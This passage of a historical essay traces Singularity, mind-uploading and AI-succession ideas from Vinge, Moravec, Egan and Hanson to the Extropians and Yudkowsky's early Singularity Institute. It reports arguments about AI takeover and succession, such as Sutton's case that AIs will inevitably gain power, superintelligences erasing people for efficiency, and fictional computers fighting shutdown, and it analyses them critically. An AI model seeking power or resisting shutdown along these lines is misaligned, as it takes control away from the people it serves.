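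Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but conceded that he had not. A few amplified individuals might form a sinister elite. They would also keep the instincts that humans evolved in deadly competition, which a newly built mind might lack. He claimed only that amplification might give people more options.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called the prisoner's mind "weakly superhuman" because it is an ordinary mind that runs a million times faster than his masters' minds. A strongly superhuman mind would also think in better ways. To show the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind very fast. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live a thousand years in about nine hours, but Vinge doubted that it would reach a single human insight.

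The distinction also clarifies the novelist's problem. An author can portray weak superhumanity by spending a month on a remark the character makes in a second, about two and a half million times as long, but no amount of extra time would let him write a strongly superhuman character. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence used the weak model, and that the strong one was a better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

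Vinge found even the best outcome disturbing. He thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would repeat itself, and one that grew enough would have little in common with the person it had been. He told Kelly that this growth would be like pouring a thimble of dye into a bath, then a swimming pool, and finally the Atlantic. He also thought that if minds could merge and divide, ideas of good and evil that assume separate, lasting persons would no longer apply.

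### The fiction in the reference list

Nine of the essay's 30 references are works of fiction. A slightly revised text, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), has 32 references and adds a tenth work of fiction, Asimov's "Runaround".

| Work | What Vinge cites it for | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Hannes Alfvén, *The End of Man?* | Growing awareness of the Singularity since the 1960s | Credit |
| Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die" | Direct links between brains and computers | Credit |
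| Greg Bear, "Blood Music" | Major changes within hours; growing awareness | Illustration, credit |
| Frank Herbert, *Dune* | Laws against thinking machines | Illustration |
| Larry Niven, "The Ethics of Madness" | A long-lived mind that repeats itself | Illustration |
| Olaf Stapledon, *Star Maker* | Writers once set such events millions of years ahead | Evidence |
| Michael Swanwick, *Vacuum Flowers* | A network that wakes up along with humanity, as a nightmare | Illustration |
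| Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" | Growing awareness; links between brains and computers | Credit |
| Vinge, *True Names* | An artificial mind on slow hardware | Illustration |
| Asimov, "Runaround" (revised text only) | Rules built into a machine | Credit |

Stapledon's novel shows where an author of the 1930s could place posthuman events, which is evidence about writers and not about what machines will do. Bear's "Blood Music" comes closest to fictional evidence. Vinge argues for rapid change on the grounds that faster minds would speed up progress, but for change within hours he cites only Bear's story. In 2003 he used the story again as his example of a "hard takeoff", a transition that takes a few hundred hours. His arguments about hardware, competition and confinement do not depend on any of the ten works.

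When Blaschke asked Vinge whether the idea owed more to his background in science fiction or in mathematics, Vinge said he could not tell. The essay's effect on later fiction is clearer. Locus, a trade magazine for the field, called it "hugely influential among SF writers" and said many had used it as a starting point for their own stories.

### Objections from scientists and novelists

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought a more critical examination of Vinge's singularity idea than it usually received. He reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge answered every contributor, and a two-week discussion on the extropians' mailing list followed.

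Several of them objected to the word "unknowable". In the interview with Kelly, which Elon University dates to January 1995, Vinge had said that what lay beyond the Singularity was completely unknowable. Hanson replied that goldfish cannot understand people because goldfish cannot think abstractly at all, but that people can, so they should be able to understand a much more capable mind at least in general terms. Nick Bostrom pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it good. He thought people could predict a good deal from a superintelligence's values, even if its only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches.

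Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He had also come to think that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human's, but supported by extraordinarily good intuition. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied on this point and that the central issue was now timing. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it leaves room for fiction about a future with superhuman intelligence.

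On timing, Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers more productive for decades, yet chips had not begun to improve faster, because they had become harder to design. Good had left this possibility out of his 1965 argument. Max More added that even very fast minds would have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and companies. He expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity. Vinge defended a fast transition mostly by analogy with past progress, which cannot show whether the next improvements will be harder to find. He said that a slow transition would be far safer and that he hoped for one.

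The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought a small group that raced ahead would still need everyone else for its physical needs. Vinge disagreed because he expected such beings to have their own infrastructure soon. He was more receptive to the physicist Michael Nielsen, who observed that people have never displaced bacteria and suggested that superhuman machines might likewise want things that people do not. Vinge said they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, though second- and third-rate superhumans could still be stuck on Earth with humans.

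Another novelist, David Brin, placed the Singularity in a long tradition of bright people hoping to transcend the human condition. Vinge replied that he had probably come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He likewise wanted to agree when Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable, but he noted that many successful ideologies had won followers by claiming both things, whether or not the claims were true.

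## Uploaded minds, copies and machine descendants, 1956 to 2026

Vinge could not portray minds far above his own, but uploading gave novelists an easier subject. A mind copied into a computer starts out thinking as its original did, so an author can follow it through the change. The copy's difficulties arise because somebody else may own the computer and there may be other copies.

### Stored citizens and sliced brains

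Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956) is set a billion years from now in Diaspar, a sealed city whose central computer stores the inhabitants' minds. The computer makes a body, loads a mind into it and, after a life of about a thousand years, returns the mind to storage until its next life. Only about one citizen in a hundred has a body at any moment. Nobody in Diaspar doubts that a citizen who returns is the same person. Clarke was more interested in the effect on the city, which hardly changes because it brings back the same people forever. His plot begins with a rare exception, a young man who has had no earlier lives.

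In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), Cobb Anderson, an old engineer who once freed the robots on the Moon from Asimov's laws, accepts their offer of immortality. They have to cut up his brain to extract the information in it. His mind then runs on a refrigerated computer in an ice-cream truck, which controls his new robot body remotely. Unlike Clarke's citizens, who never have to worry about their computer breaking down, Anderson survives only if his computer is kept cold.

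### Moravec's operation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described uploading as a surgical procedure. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), keeps the patient awake throughout:

1. A robot surgeon lays a hand full of instruments on the brain, scans the top few millimetres and records the signals passing among the neurons.
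2. It writes a program that models this layer and gives the program the same inputs that the tissue is receiving.
3. Surgeon and patient compare the program's outputs with those of the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they nearly match.
4. The patient holds down a button that feeds the program's outputs to the rest of the brain in place of the tissue's. Moravec expects the patient to notice no difference.
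5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new body.

A patient whose whole brain was copied at once might reasonably fear that the original had died and a replica had woken up. Moravec's procedure has no obvious moment of death, but its small steps do not guarantee that the same person comes out at the end. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which a series of intermediate cases connects two clearly different people. The button shows only that the rest of the brain behaves as before, and by the last layers the patient's report of feeling no difference is itself largely the program's output.

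Moravec estimated the computing power required from the retina, which sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. Programs that did similar work needed at least 100 instructions for each signal. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he scaled up by a compromise factor of 10,000:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 × 10,000 = 10 trillion instructions per second.

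Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. On that trend, a supercomputer would match the brain's computing power in a little over twenty years and a personal computer would in forty. If the brain's computing power were a hundred times higher than estimated, both dates would be only about thirteen years later. Like Vinge's forecast, the estimate leaves out the software.

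Uploaded people could think a thousand times faster, keep backups and exchange memories. Moravec expected that they would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, and that the idea of a separate person would lose its meaning. This seems inconsistent with the operation, which carefully preserves one person's identity. According to an online biography, *Hans Moravec*, Clarke called Moravec's later book *Robot* "the most awesome work of controlled imagination I have ever encountered".

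### Whether to welcome machine descendants

Moravec expected machines to surpass people whether or not anyone uploaded their mind. He called the machines our "artificial progeny" and thought they would carry human culture forward much faster than biology allows. He saw uploading as a way to join them, because he did not want to spend a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk.

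The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued the opposing case in The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He thought a patient might well fail to notice when the surgeon disabled a small part of the brain. As the surgeon disabled more, less of the patient would remain to notice, and awareness could fade while the computer carried on. Penrose also considered the philosopher John Searle's view that a computer could reproduce everything a brain does without being conscious. If Searle is right and people follow Moravec's advice, unconscious robots will rule the planet. George Eliot had imagined such successors to humanity in 1879.

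Penrose believed that the brain does something no computation can reproduce. If so, computers would never truly understand anything, and people would stay in charge. Few of his readers could have tested that claim, but his other objection did not depend on it. He thought science fiction could usefully open up new possibilities, but complained that Moravec had not shown "where the science ends and the science fiction begins".

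Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped to found reinforcement learning, is a current defender of succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable in four steps:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that could settle how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on past the human level to superintelligence.
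4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The fourth step is the least secure, because intelligence leads to power only in something that seeks power or receives it from others. Lem's Golem, for example, preferred philosophy. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, and Sutton defends it separately, as a change from a universe of things that copy themselves to one of designed things. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to dread, and in *The future of AI* he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also holds, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

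Patel accepted the four steps but did not find them reassuring. He said that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would hand power to a generation of them because they were kin. He suggested treating AIs as parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning their careers. Sutton answered that humanity's record is poor and that people control little of the future anyway, though he agreed that any change should be voluntary. It is hard to see how it could be if succession is inevitable, since it would also happen to people who refuse it. *Handing over humanity* describes the same resignation without Sutton's enthusiasm. Teslo (2026) quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expects a machine to rule humanity permanently and calls this "not my preferred outcome".

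Moravec wanted both to have machine descendants and to become one, but people can want either without the other. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label covers only people who would hand the world to AIs. It leaves out those who want an obedient superintelligence to turn them into posthumans, who would then replace everybody else. Someone who wants to stay biological may be replaced under either plan.

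### Which copy is you

The Australian writer Greg Egan explored a question that Moravec's test leaves open. In "Learning to Be Me" (1990), everyone has a small computer called a jewel inside their skull. It receives the same sensations as the brain, and a device called the teacher corrects it whenever its outputs differ from the brain's. In early adulthood, most people have their brain removed, and the jewel controls the body from then on.

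The narrator puts this off because he is afraid of dying. One day he finds that he cannot move, while his body carries on without him. He realises that he is the jewel, and that his thoughts have diverged from the brain's because the teacher has broken down. He can only watch as the brain overcomes its fear and goes through with the operation. The surgeons destroy the brain, and he takes over the body without telling anyone.

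A defender of uploading can reply that one mind was running on two machines until the fault divided it, and that without the fault nobody would have died. A critic can say that there were always two minds and that the operation kills one of them every time. The teacher's measurements couldn't settle this dispute, because the teacher compares only outputs, as Moravec's surgeon and patient do. Egan may have read *Mind Children*, published two years earlier, but the resemblance alone doesn't show it.

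In *Permutation City* (1994), Egan asked whether a mind needs continuous computation. Paul Durham runs an uploaded Copy of himself that counts from one to ten. He has its successive states computed at longer and longer intervals, then out of order and on machines scattered around the world. The Copy notices nothing, because each state includes the right memories no matter when it is computed. Durham concludes that a mind could assemble itself from events anywhere, even from specks of dust spread through space and time. He persuades rich Copies to pay for a simulated universe that he will start and then switch off, trusting it to continue by itself, and in the novel it does.

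Durham's experiment supports a weaker claim, because a mind that does not notice gaps between calculations might still need the calculations. If scattered dust were enough, every possible experience would occur somewhere, and chaotic ones would vastly outnumber orderly ones. People should then expect the world to dissolve into nonsense at any moment, but it never does. Egan later raised this objection himself on his website.

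The novel also deals with what people owe to simulated beings. Durham's earlier Copies woke up, understood what they were and ended their own existence, so he disables the command that would let the next one do the same. This Copy remembers planning the experiment as the man who would stay outside, but now he wants to leave. Elsewhere in the book, intelligent creatures evolve inside a simulated world. Egan later regretted treating that so lightly, because evolving them would mean billions of creatures struggling and dying.

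He gave simulated minds legal protection in *Diaspora* (1997), where most people live as software in communities called polises. Once a new mind becomes self-aware, nobody can alter or stop it without its consent. This would have protected Durham's Copy from him. It also prevents anyone from helping a citizen who goes mad and is too confused to ask, so the program that creates new minds has to be careful with untried designs.

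Bostrom described a similar danger, which he called "mind crime", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). To predict how people will behave, a computer might simulate them in such detail that the simulations are conscious, and then delete them. Durham knew that his Copy could suffer, but the owners of Bostrom's computer may never learn that its calculations cause suffering as a by-product, perhaps on an enormous scale. Egan's law would help only if somebody could tell which programs are aware of themselves. Bostrom knew of Egan's novels by 2008, but he could have reached this worry without them, by supposing that simulated people can feel.

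### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They based their roadmap on a workshop with neuroscientists and engineers in 2007, which deliberately left out ethics, identity and economics. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal workings. If a brain in state x receives input I and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that

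x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

then an emulation has to follow the same rule, while a simulation only has to give matching outputs. By this standard, Egan's teacher guarantees no more than a simulation.

The central hypothesis is that builders could work from a complete list of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, without understanding how the brain produces thought. Because nobody had tested this, Sandberg and Bostrom adopted computer scientist Nick Szabo's proposal that designers of untested technology list their assumptions and the experiments that could prove them wrong.

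That discipline counts against Moravec's operation. A living brain moves with each heartbeat, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats, and the surgeon would have to track that movement while connecting to individual cells. Anyone who could do this could more easily take apart a dead brain and scan the pieces, which is closer to what Rucker's robots do.

A short history at the back of the roadmap traces the idea to J. D. Bernal in 1929 and lists fiction by Clarke, Roger Zelazny, Bertil Mårtensson and Rucker. It calls Egan's stories "of particular note" for their technical and philosophical detail. The history misdates *Software*, misspells Zelazny's name and refers readers to Wikipedia for more examples, so the list looks more like an acknowledgement than a record of sources. It credits the first careful analysis to a 1989 technical report by Ralph Merkle, who predicted that a complete map of the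 brain's connections was only a few decades away.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

### What copies do to wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994), who had spent nine years in AI research, asked what would happen if uploading worked before anyone could write human-level AI. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer and someone who offers to pay for a copy of her. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on what it could earn. The copy would need no childhood or law school, and it could borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

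An invented example shows what follows. Suppose a city has 1,000 lawyers earning $50 an hour, and that clients spend $50,000 an hour on legal work whatever the price. A human lawyer needs $10 an hour to live. A copy costs $2 an hour to run, and copying is free. With N equally good lawyers, the hourly wage is

$50,000 ÷ N.

At the original wage, a new copy earns $48 an hour more than it costs, so people make more copies. When there are 5,000 lawyers, the wage is $10 and humans begin to leave the profession. Copying remains profitable until there are 25,000 lawyers and the wage is $2, which no human can live on. Clients then get 25 times as much legal work for the same money. If repaying the hardware loan adds a dollar an hour to the cost of a copy, the wage stops falling at $3.

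Several assumptions have to hold:

- Nobody has AI that does the same work more cheaply than a copy.
- Running a copy costs less than keeping a human alive.
- Governments allow copying, or cannot prevent it.
- At least a few capable uploads will work for bare running costs, and they do not agree among themselves to keep wages up.
- Demand for labour does not grow as fast as the supply of copies.

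Hanson thought the fourth assumption would soon become true. Most people would refuse to live at subsistence level, but the few who accepted would make the most copies. Investors would look for these people because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. After enough copying, most uploads would be people who value life even when it is hard.

The first assumption has fared worse. In a talk about his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson said that experienced AI researchers typically estimate that their field has covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human abilities in the past twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries. But ordinary AI systems already help to build their successors, so they may well drive down wages before any upload exists. The argument about competition would then apply to them, with the cost of running an AI replacing the $2.

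*The Age of Em* describes a society of such copies, which Hanson calls ems, who work in dense cities and descend mostly from a few hundred people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says he usually reacts to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

One objection concerns people who live on their wages. Hanson replied that total wealth would rise, so anyone who owned shares could stop working and still get richer. For everyone else, he suggested taxing copies instead of banning them, but admitted that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec proposed a similar plan for workers displaced by robots, using company taxes to lower the retirement age gradually until it reaches birth. Both plans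 need a government that still answers to humans after they have become a small part of the economy. Hanson noted that one vote per person would need substantial changes once people could copy themselves.

Another objection is moral. Hanson thought the copies' poverty was acceptable because they would prefer many poor copies to one rich one, as parents accept the expense of children. But lenders and competition would have selected the copies for that preference, so their contentment would give anyone else little reason to approve of the result.

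Hanson's paper draws little on fiction. He cites one novel, Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man* (1991), as a fictional account of scanning and modelling a brain, alongside Merkle's technical report on whether that is feasible. He thanks Vinge and Moravec for comments and says that many of the discussions behind the paper took place on the extropians' mailing list. His argument about wages rests on labour economics and natural selection and does not depend on Platt's novel.

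### Priced out, and turned into a product

Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) casts doubt on Hanson's advice to own shares. Stross is a British novelist who later criticised technology billionaires for treating science fiction as a set of plans. His book follows one family through the twenty-first century and beyond. The family's early members prosper by being quicker than everyone else. Later, machine intelligences and self-running companies trade under a system called Economics 2.0, which unaltered humans cannot understand. People can join only by altering their minds so much that they are hardly human. The new traders dismantle the inner planets to build computers, and the remaining humans move to the outer solar system.

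In Hanson's model, humans lose their wages but keep their investments. That requires them to understand what they own or find an honest agent who does, and it requires the traders to respect their property. Stross's humans cannot understand what they own, and the traders are under no pressure to pay them. Stross does not show that markets must develop this way. A court could protect slow owners from fast traders, but somebody would have to design that court before the traders outgrew it.

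The British writer qntm (Sam Hughes) imagined an uploaded mind that works without wages. "Lena" (2021) takes the form of an encyclopedia article about MMAcevedo, the first working scan of a human brain, made in 2031 from a young researcher named Miguel Acevedo. He loses legal control of the file, which spreads around the world, and he comes to wish that every copy could be deleted. The article describes the scan as a technical product, explaining which jobs it does well, how to obtain its cooperation and how long it lasts under heavy workloads. According to one passage, which readers quoted in the online discussion *A harrowing vision of mind uploading*, the scan develops dementia at 59 "with ideal care". The calm tone makes the story horrifying, because nothing in the article suggests that its writer sees a person being harmed. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator,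 2023) compares this treatment of a scan as a tool with the way people use language models and image generators.

Hanson had foreseen part of this in 1994, when he warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slavery. He advised against treating uploads as property, chiefly because sharply separated groups tend to rebel. Acevedo's copies can't rebel, because each one wakes with the same memories from 2031, knowing nothing of what happened to the others, and if it refuses to work, its owner can delete it and start again.

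## Science fiction readers found an AI safety institute, 1988 to 2000

In 1988 two graduate students in California started a magazine, and the mailing list where Hanson tried out his ideas about uploads grew out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the list, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. He has described exactly how a science fiction writer led him to this work, so his case is useful for judging what the fiction contributed.

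### The Extropians

The students were Max More and a friend who used the name T. O. Morrow. They called the magazine *Extropy* and printed 50 copies of the first issue. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, described the magazine in his essay *The Extropian Creed* as "a wild mix of sci-fi-meets-reality thinking", covering subjects from life extension to uploading. More was born Max O'Connor and, according to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, changed his surname as a constant reminder to improve himself.

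"Extropy" is meant as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, and Extropians are people who want to increase it. The word may have come from fiction. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* credits Diane Duane's *Star Trek* novel *The Wounded Sky* (1983) with first using it for a possible transhuman future. But *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, dates the word to 1967, and anyone could have coined it by changing the prefix of "entropy".

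The magazine reached 17 issues by 1996. Reboil's *Extropy*, an online index, lists two articles each by Hans Moravec, by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, and by Ralph Merkle, who had written the technical report on mapping the brain. The second issue carried More's review of Moravec's *Mind Children*. Readers therefore met speculation by scientists and novelists side by side, sometimes from the same person. An Extropian who believed in uploading in 1990 could have got the idea from Rucker's *Software*, from Moravec's book or from someone who had read either.

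More and his co-founder set up the Extropy Institute in 1990 and its mailing list in 1991. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), the Observer's cover story in March 1995, described the group as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan met a member named Jay Prime Positive, who was choosing the body he would inhabit after uploading. The article named Hanson as the chief thinker at *Extropy* magazine.

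Yudkowsky was posting to the list by November 1996. Bostrom found it the same year, while he was a student in London, and became an active participant. Anders Sandberg, who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, told Khatchadourian to imagine listening in on the debates of "the Italian Futurists or early Surrealists". In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg to comment on Vinge's Singularity, along with the novelists Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick.

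Members most clearly discussed Vinge's fiction, and somebody posted the machine chapters of Butler's *Erewhon* the following year. Ideas also went from the list into fiction. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More recalled Charles Stross saying that he got the many ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the list. If More's memory is right, some ideas that researchers later found in *Accelerando* may have originated with the Extropians.

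### A sentence on page 47

The open discussion of Vinge's Singularity began on 6 September 1998. Just after midnight that day, Yudkowsky posted a message about how he had come to the subject. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) starts from Vinge's old wish for interstellar empires.

Yudkowsky had grown up with similar wishes. He had a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's non-fiction book about scientists with extravagant plans, and he wanted to be uploaded, walk through his favourite science fiction and fantasy worlds, build his own planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47, he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would "pass beyond our understanding". His first thought was "Yes, he's right", and his next was "I now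 know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

This is much better evidence than Minsky's recollection of "Runaround" after fifty years. Yudkowsky was looking back about two years, since he wrote that he read the sentence a few months before publishing an essay that dates from 1996. He quoted the passage again, with the page number, in a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which he later reposted in a message headed *Re: What is the singularity?*. Vinge was taking part in the 1998 discussion, which might have encouraged a compliment, but Yudkowsky used the story mainly to explain his own mistakes.

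The sentence that changed Yudkowsky's plans was commentary by Vinge, not part of a story. The longer quotation in the letter shows Vinge writing in his own voice about trying to extrapolate technology and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss". Vinge had reached the idea while trying to write science fiction, and Yudkowsky came across it in a volume of science fiction. The post therefore documents the influence of a science fiction writer rather than that of a plot.

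The evidence that Vinge's sentence motivated Yudkowsky is clearer than the evidence that it gave him an argument. The sentence gives a reason to expect surprises from greater minds, but no reason to expect such minds soon, or to expect them to be kind or dangerous. Yudkowsky reached his own conclusions about these questions, and his view of the danger changed. At first he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical", and concluded that he would survive and become one. (He took the word "Powers" from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where Vinge uses it for superintelligences.) By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out their "taking us apart for spare atoms". Since he accepted Vinge's sentence throughout, it can't have supplied the argument for either view.

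Yudkowsky had previously thought that the Powers would erase people only if people threatened them, but he now accepted that "simple efficiency may require it". In *2001* and *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the computer fights because people try to switch it off, whereas efficiency would be a reason to erase even people who offered no resistance. Yudkowsky did not say what had changed his mind, but the debate itself is at least as likely a source as any novel. Bostrom's comment, written before the open discussion began, had already mentioned a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn the universe into park benches.

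He also did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater", and he wrote that his dedication was almost the same whether the probabilities of the dark outcomes were 0 or 90 per cent. Some invented values show what this position requires. Let a future in which people become posthuman be worth 1, a future in which their successors kill them be worth s, and a future without the Singularity be worth d. If p is the probability that the successors kill everyone, pursuing the Singularity is better when

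(1 − p) + p × s > d.

With p at 0, this holds whenever d is below 1. With p at 0.9 and d at 0.5, s has to be above about 0.44. If p is still 0.9, someone who sees no value in a world with successors but no people would have to think a future without the Singularity is worth less than a tenth of the best one. Yudkowsky's indifference to the odds therefore depends on valuing the successors highly, as the last humans do in Campbell's "The Last Evolution", or on thinking that people have little to lose. He suggested both, and pointed out that humanity was certain to die within a billion years anyway, though that is still a long time to lose.

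Yudkowsky presented the change as a sign of progress, because he thought a good philosophy contradicts the wishes of the person who holds it. This rule helps against wishful thinking, although an unwelcome idea can still be wrong. He applied it to himself when he called his earlier hopes "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". The replies soon turned practical. In *Singularity mailing list*, one member announced a new list about superintelligence and how to achieve it, and another recommended a list for people who wanted to prepare for the Singularity or survive it.

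### Computers that speed up their own research

The essay of 1996 was "Staring into the Singularity", and by 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got "large chunks" of it wrong. Its opening lines, which Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes, turn a familiar trend into a runaway:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers do the work behind each doubling, so a doubling takes two years of work.
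3. If AIs do the research, a doubling takes two years as they experience time.
4. After the first doubling, the AIs get through those two years in one calendar year, after the next in six months, and so on.

The total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which point computing speed would be infinite. Good's argument had left open how much each new machine would improve on the last. Yudkowsky's version fixes this by assuming that every round doubles the speed, so nothing stops the process except the laws of physics.

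The weak assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose each takes c times as much work as the one before. As long as c is less than 2, the total time is

4 ÷ (2 − c) years.

If c is 1, this gives Yudkowsky's four years, and if c is 1.5, it gives eight. If c is 2, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, so every doubling takes two years, as it did when people were doing the research. Hanson's point that people make the easiest improvements first is an argument that c is well above 1.

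Another member, Eugene Leitl, disputed the first step, Yudkowsky's claim about doubling. He replied "Not true" in a November 1996 message headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*. He said that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising, and he expected progress to come in jumps as engineers reached the limits of one technology and waited for another.

In his letter of March 2000, Yudkowsky described the infinity as something he and others had "half-seriously speculated" about. He now reserved the word "Singularity" for Vinge's sense of it. He also wrote there that the opening pages of *A Fire Upon the Deep* show enhanced minds becoming more effective at enhancing intelligence. He probably used "shows" to mean "depicts", because he went straight on to the doubling argument, which does not depend on the novel. If he meant it literally, he was citing fictional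 evidence, since Vinge could just as easily have written an opening in which the minds did not become more effective.

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version of the argument many years later, when the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He returned to the question Good's argument left open: whether each improvement leads to a larger one. He thought an explosion was more probable, but he now treated this as an open question of fact.

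### Shock levels

By October 2000 Yudkowsky had also published a scale of "shock levels", which ranks people by the strangest future they can think about calmly. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* asked readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance", and told them they had probably chosen correctly if lower levels seemed boring and higher ones "flaky". It also recommended the scale for spreading ideas, since careful wording could move people up it. In a message headed *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky wrote that someone at level 2 can contemplate galactic exploration "without turning a hair". He joked that New Age believers were at about minus 3, because pyramids still impressed them.

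He was correcting people who used the levels to describe what fascinated them, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. Neither fascination nor a lack of shock shows what a person believes. In a discussion of *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian reported being able to talk comfortably about the wildest scenarios without expecting them to happen. The same commenter said that the people who consider the higher levels more correct are those who have already reached them.

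Reading science fiction is an easy way to move up such a scale. A teenager who has read fifty novels about galactic empires will probably be calm about galactic exploration, whether or not it ever happens. Calm can help people discuss a strange possibility on its merits, which was presumably the point, but it is less obviously a virtue when the possibility is that machines will kill everyone and use their atoms.

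Yudkowsky's next mailing list was called SL4, for shock level 4. Yudkowsky (2002) announced its first online chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, and explained there that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, where advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again. The chat used the Extropy Institute's server, and SL4's later chat page noted "considerable overlap" between the people in the two groups' chat rooms. Starting from advanced topics saves time, but it leaves newcomers who doubt the basics with nowhere on the list to say so.

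### An institute with a deadline

A list founded in the spring of 1999 had a similar rule. Its description, *LIST: Singularitarians*, gives its members' aim as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible" and excludes debate about the Singularity itself. Yudkowsky was by then writing a plan for doing this, and part of the plan was a non-profit organisation that would pay people to work on it full-time. The main argument of Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, has nothing to do with stories:

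1. Nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual molecules, is the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.
2. Nobody can count on its arriving slowly.
3. A mind greater than any human's could prevent the catastrophe.
4. AI is an easier way to create such a mind than improving human brains.
5. The project should therefore finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

Yudkowsky planned to reach this goal with a "seed AI", a program that begins less intelligent than people but can redesign itself, as in Good's intelligence explosion. He modeled it on Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in game-playing and chip design. He wanted volunteers to build the basic software and companies to pay for improving it, because an AI that helped programmers find mistakes would save the companies money.

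The third step is the weakest, since a mind able to prevent the catastrophe could also cause one. Yudkowsky's definitions partly hid this. He defined failure as an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System. An AI that killed everybody would itself be intelligent life, so that outcome would not meet the definition. He added, though, that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

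In the plan, Yudkowsky treated science fiction as a matter of publicity. He hoped to win over science fiction fans, among others, and expected opposition from people who had "learned their reflex reactions from watching Star Trek". If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted supporters to oppose or evade the rules, and he was prepared to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. In the preface to *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he asked readers to imagine the world a few years "before the end", with an AI on every personal computer, and predicted "a madhouse".

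The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a private team would now design the seed AI, without the volunteers or the new industry. The goal was still to reach the Singularity. The Institute, which people now remember for its warnings, began as an attempt to build AI as quickly as possible and only later turned to making it safe.

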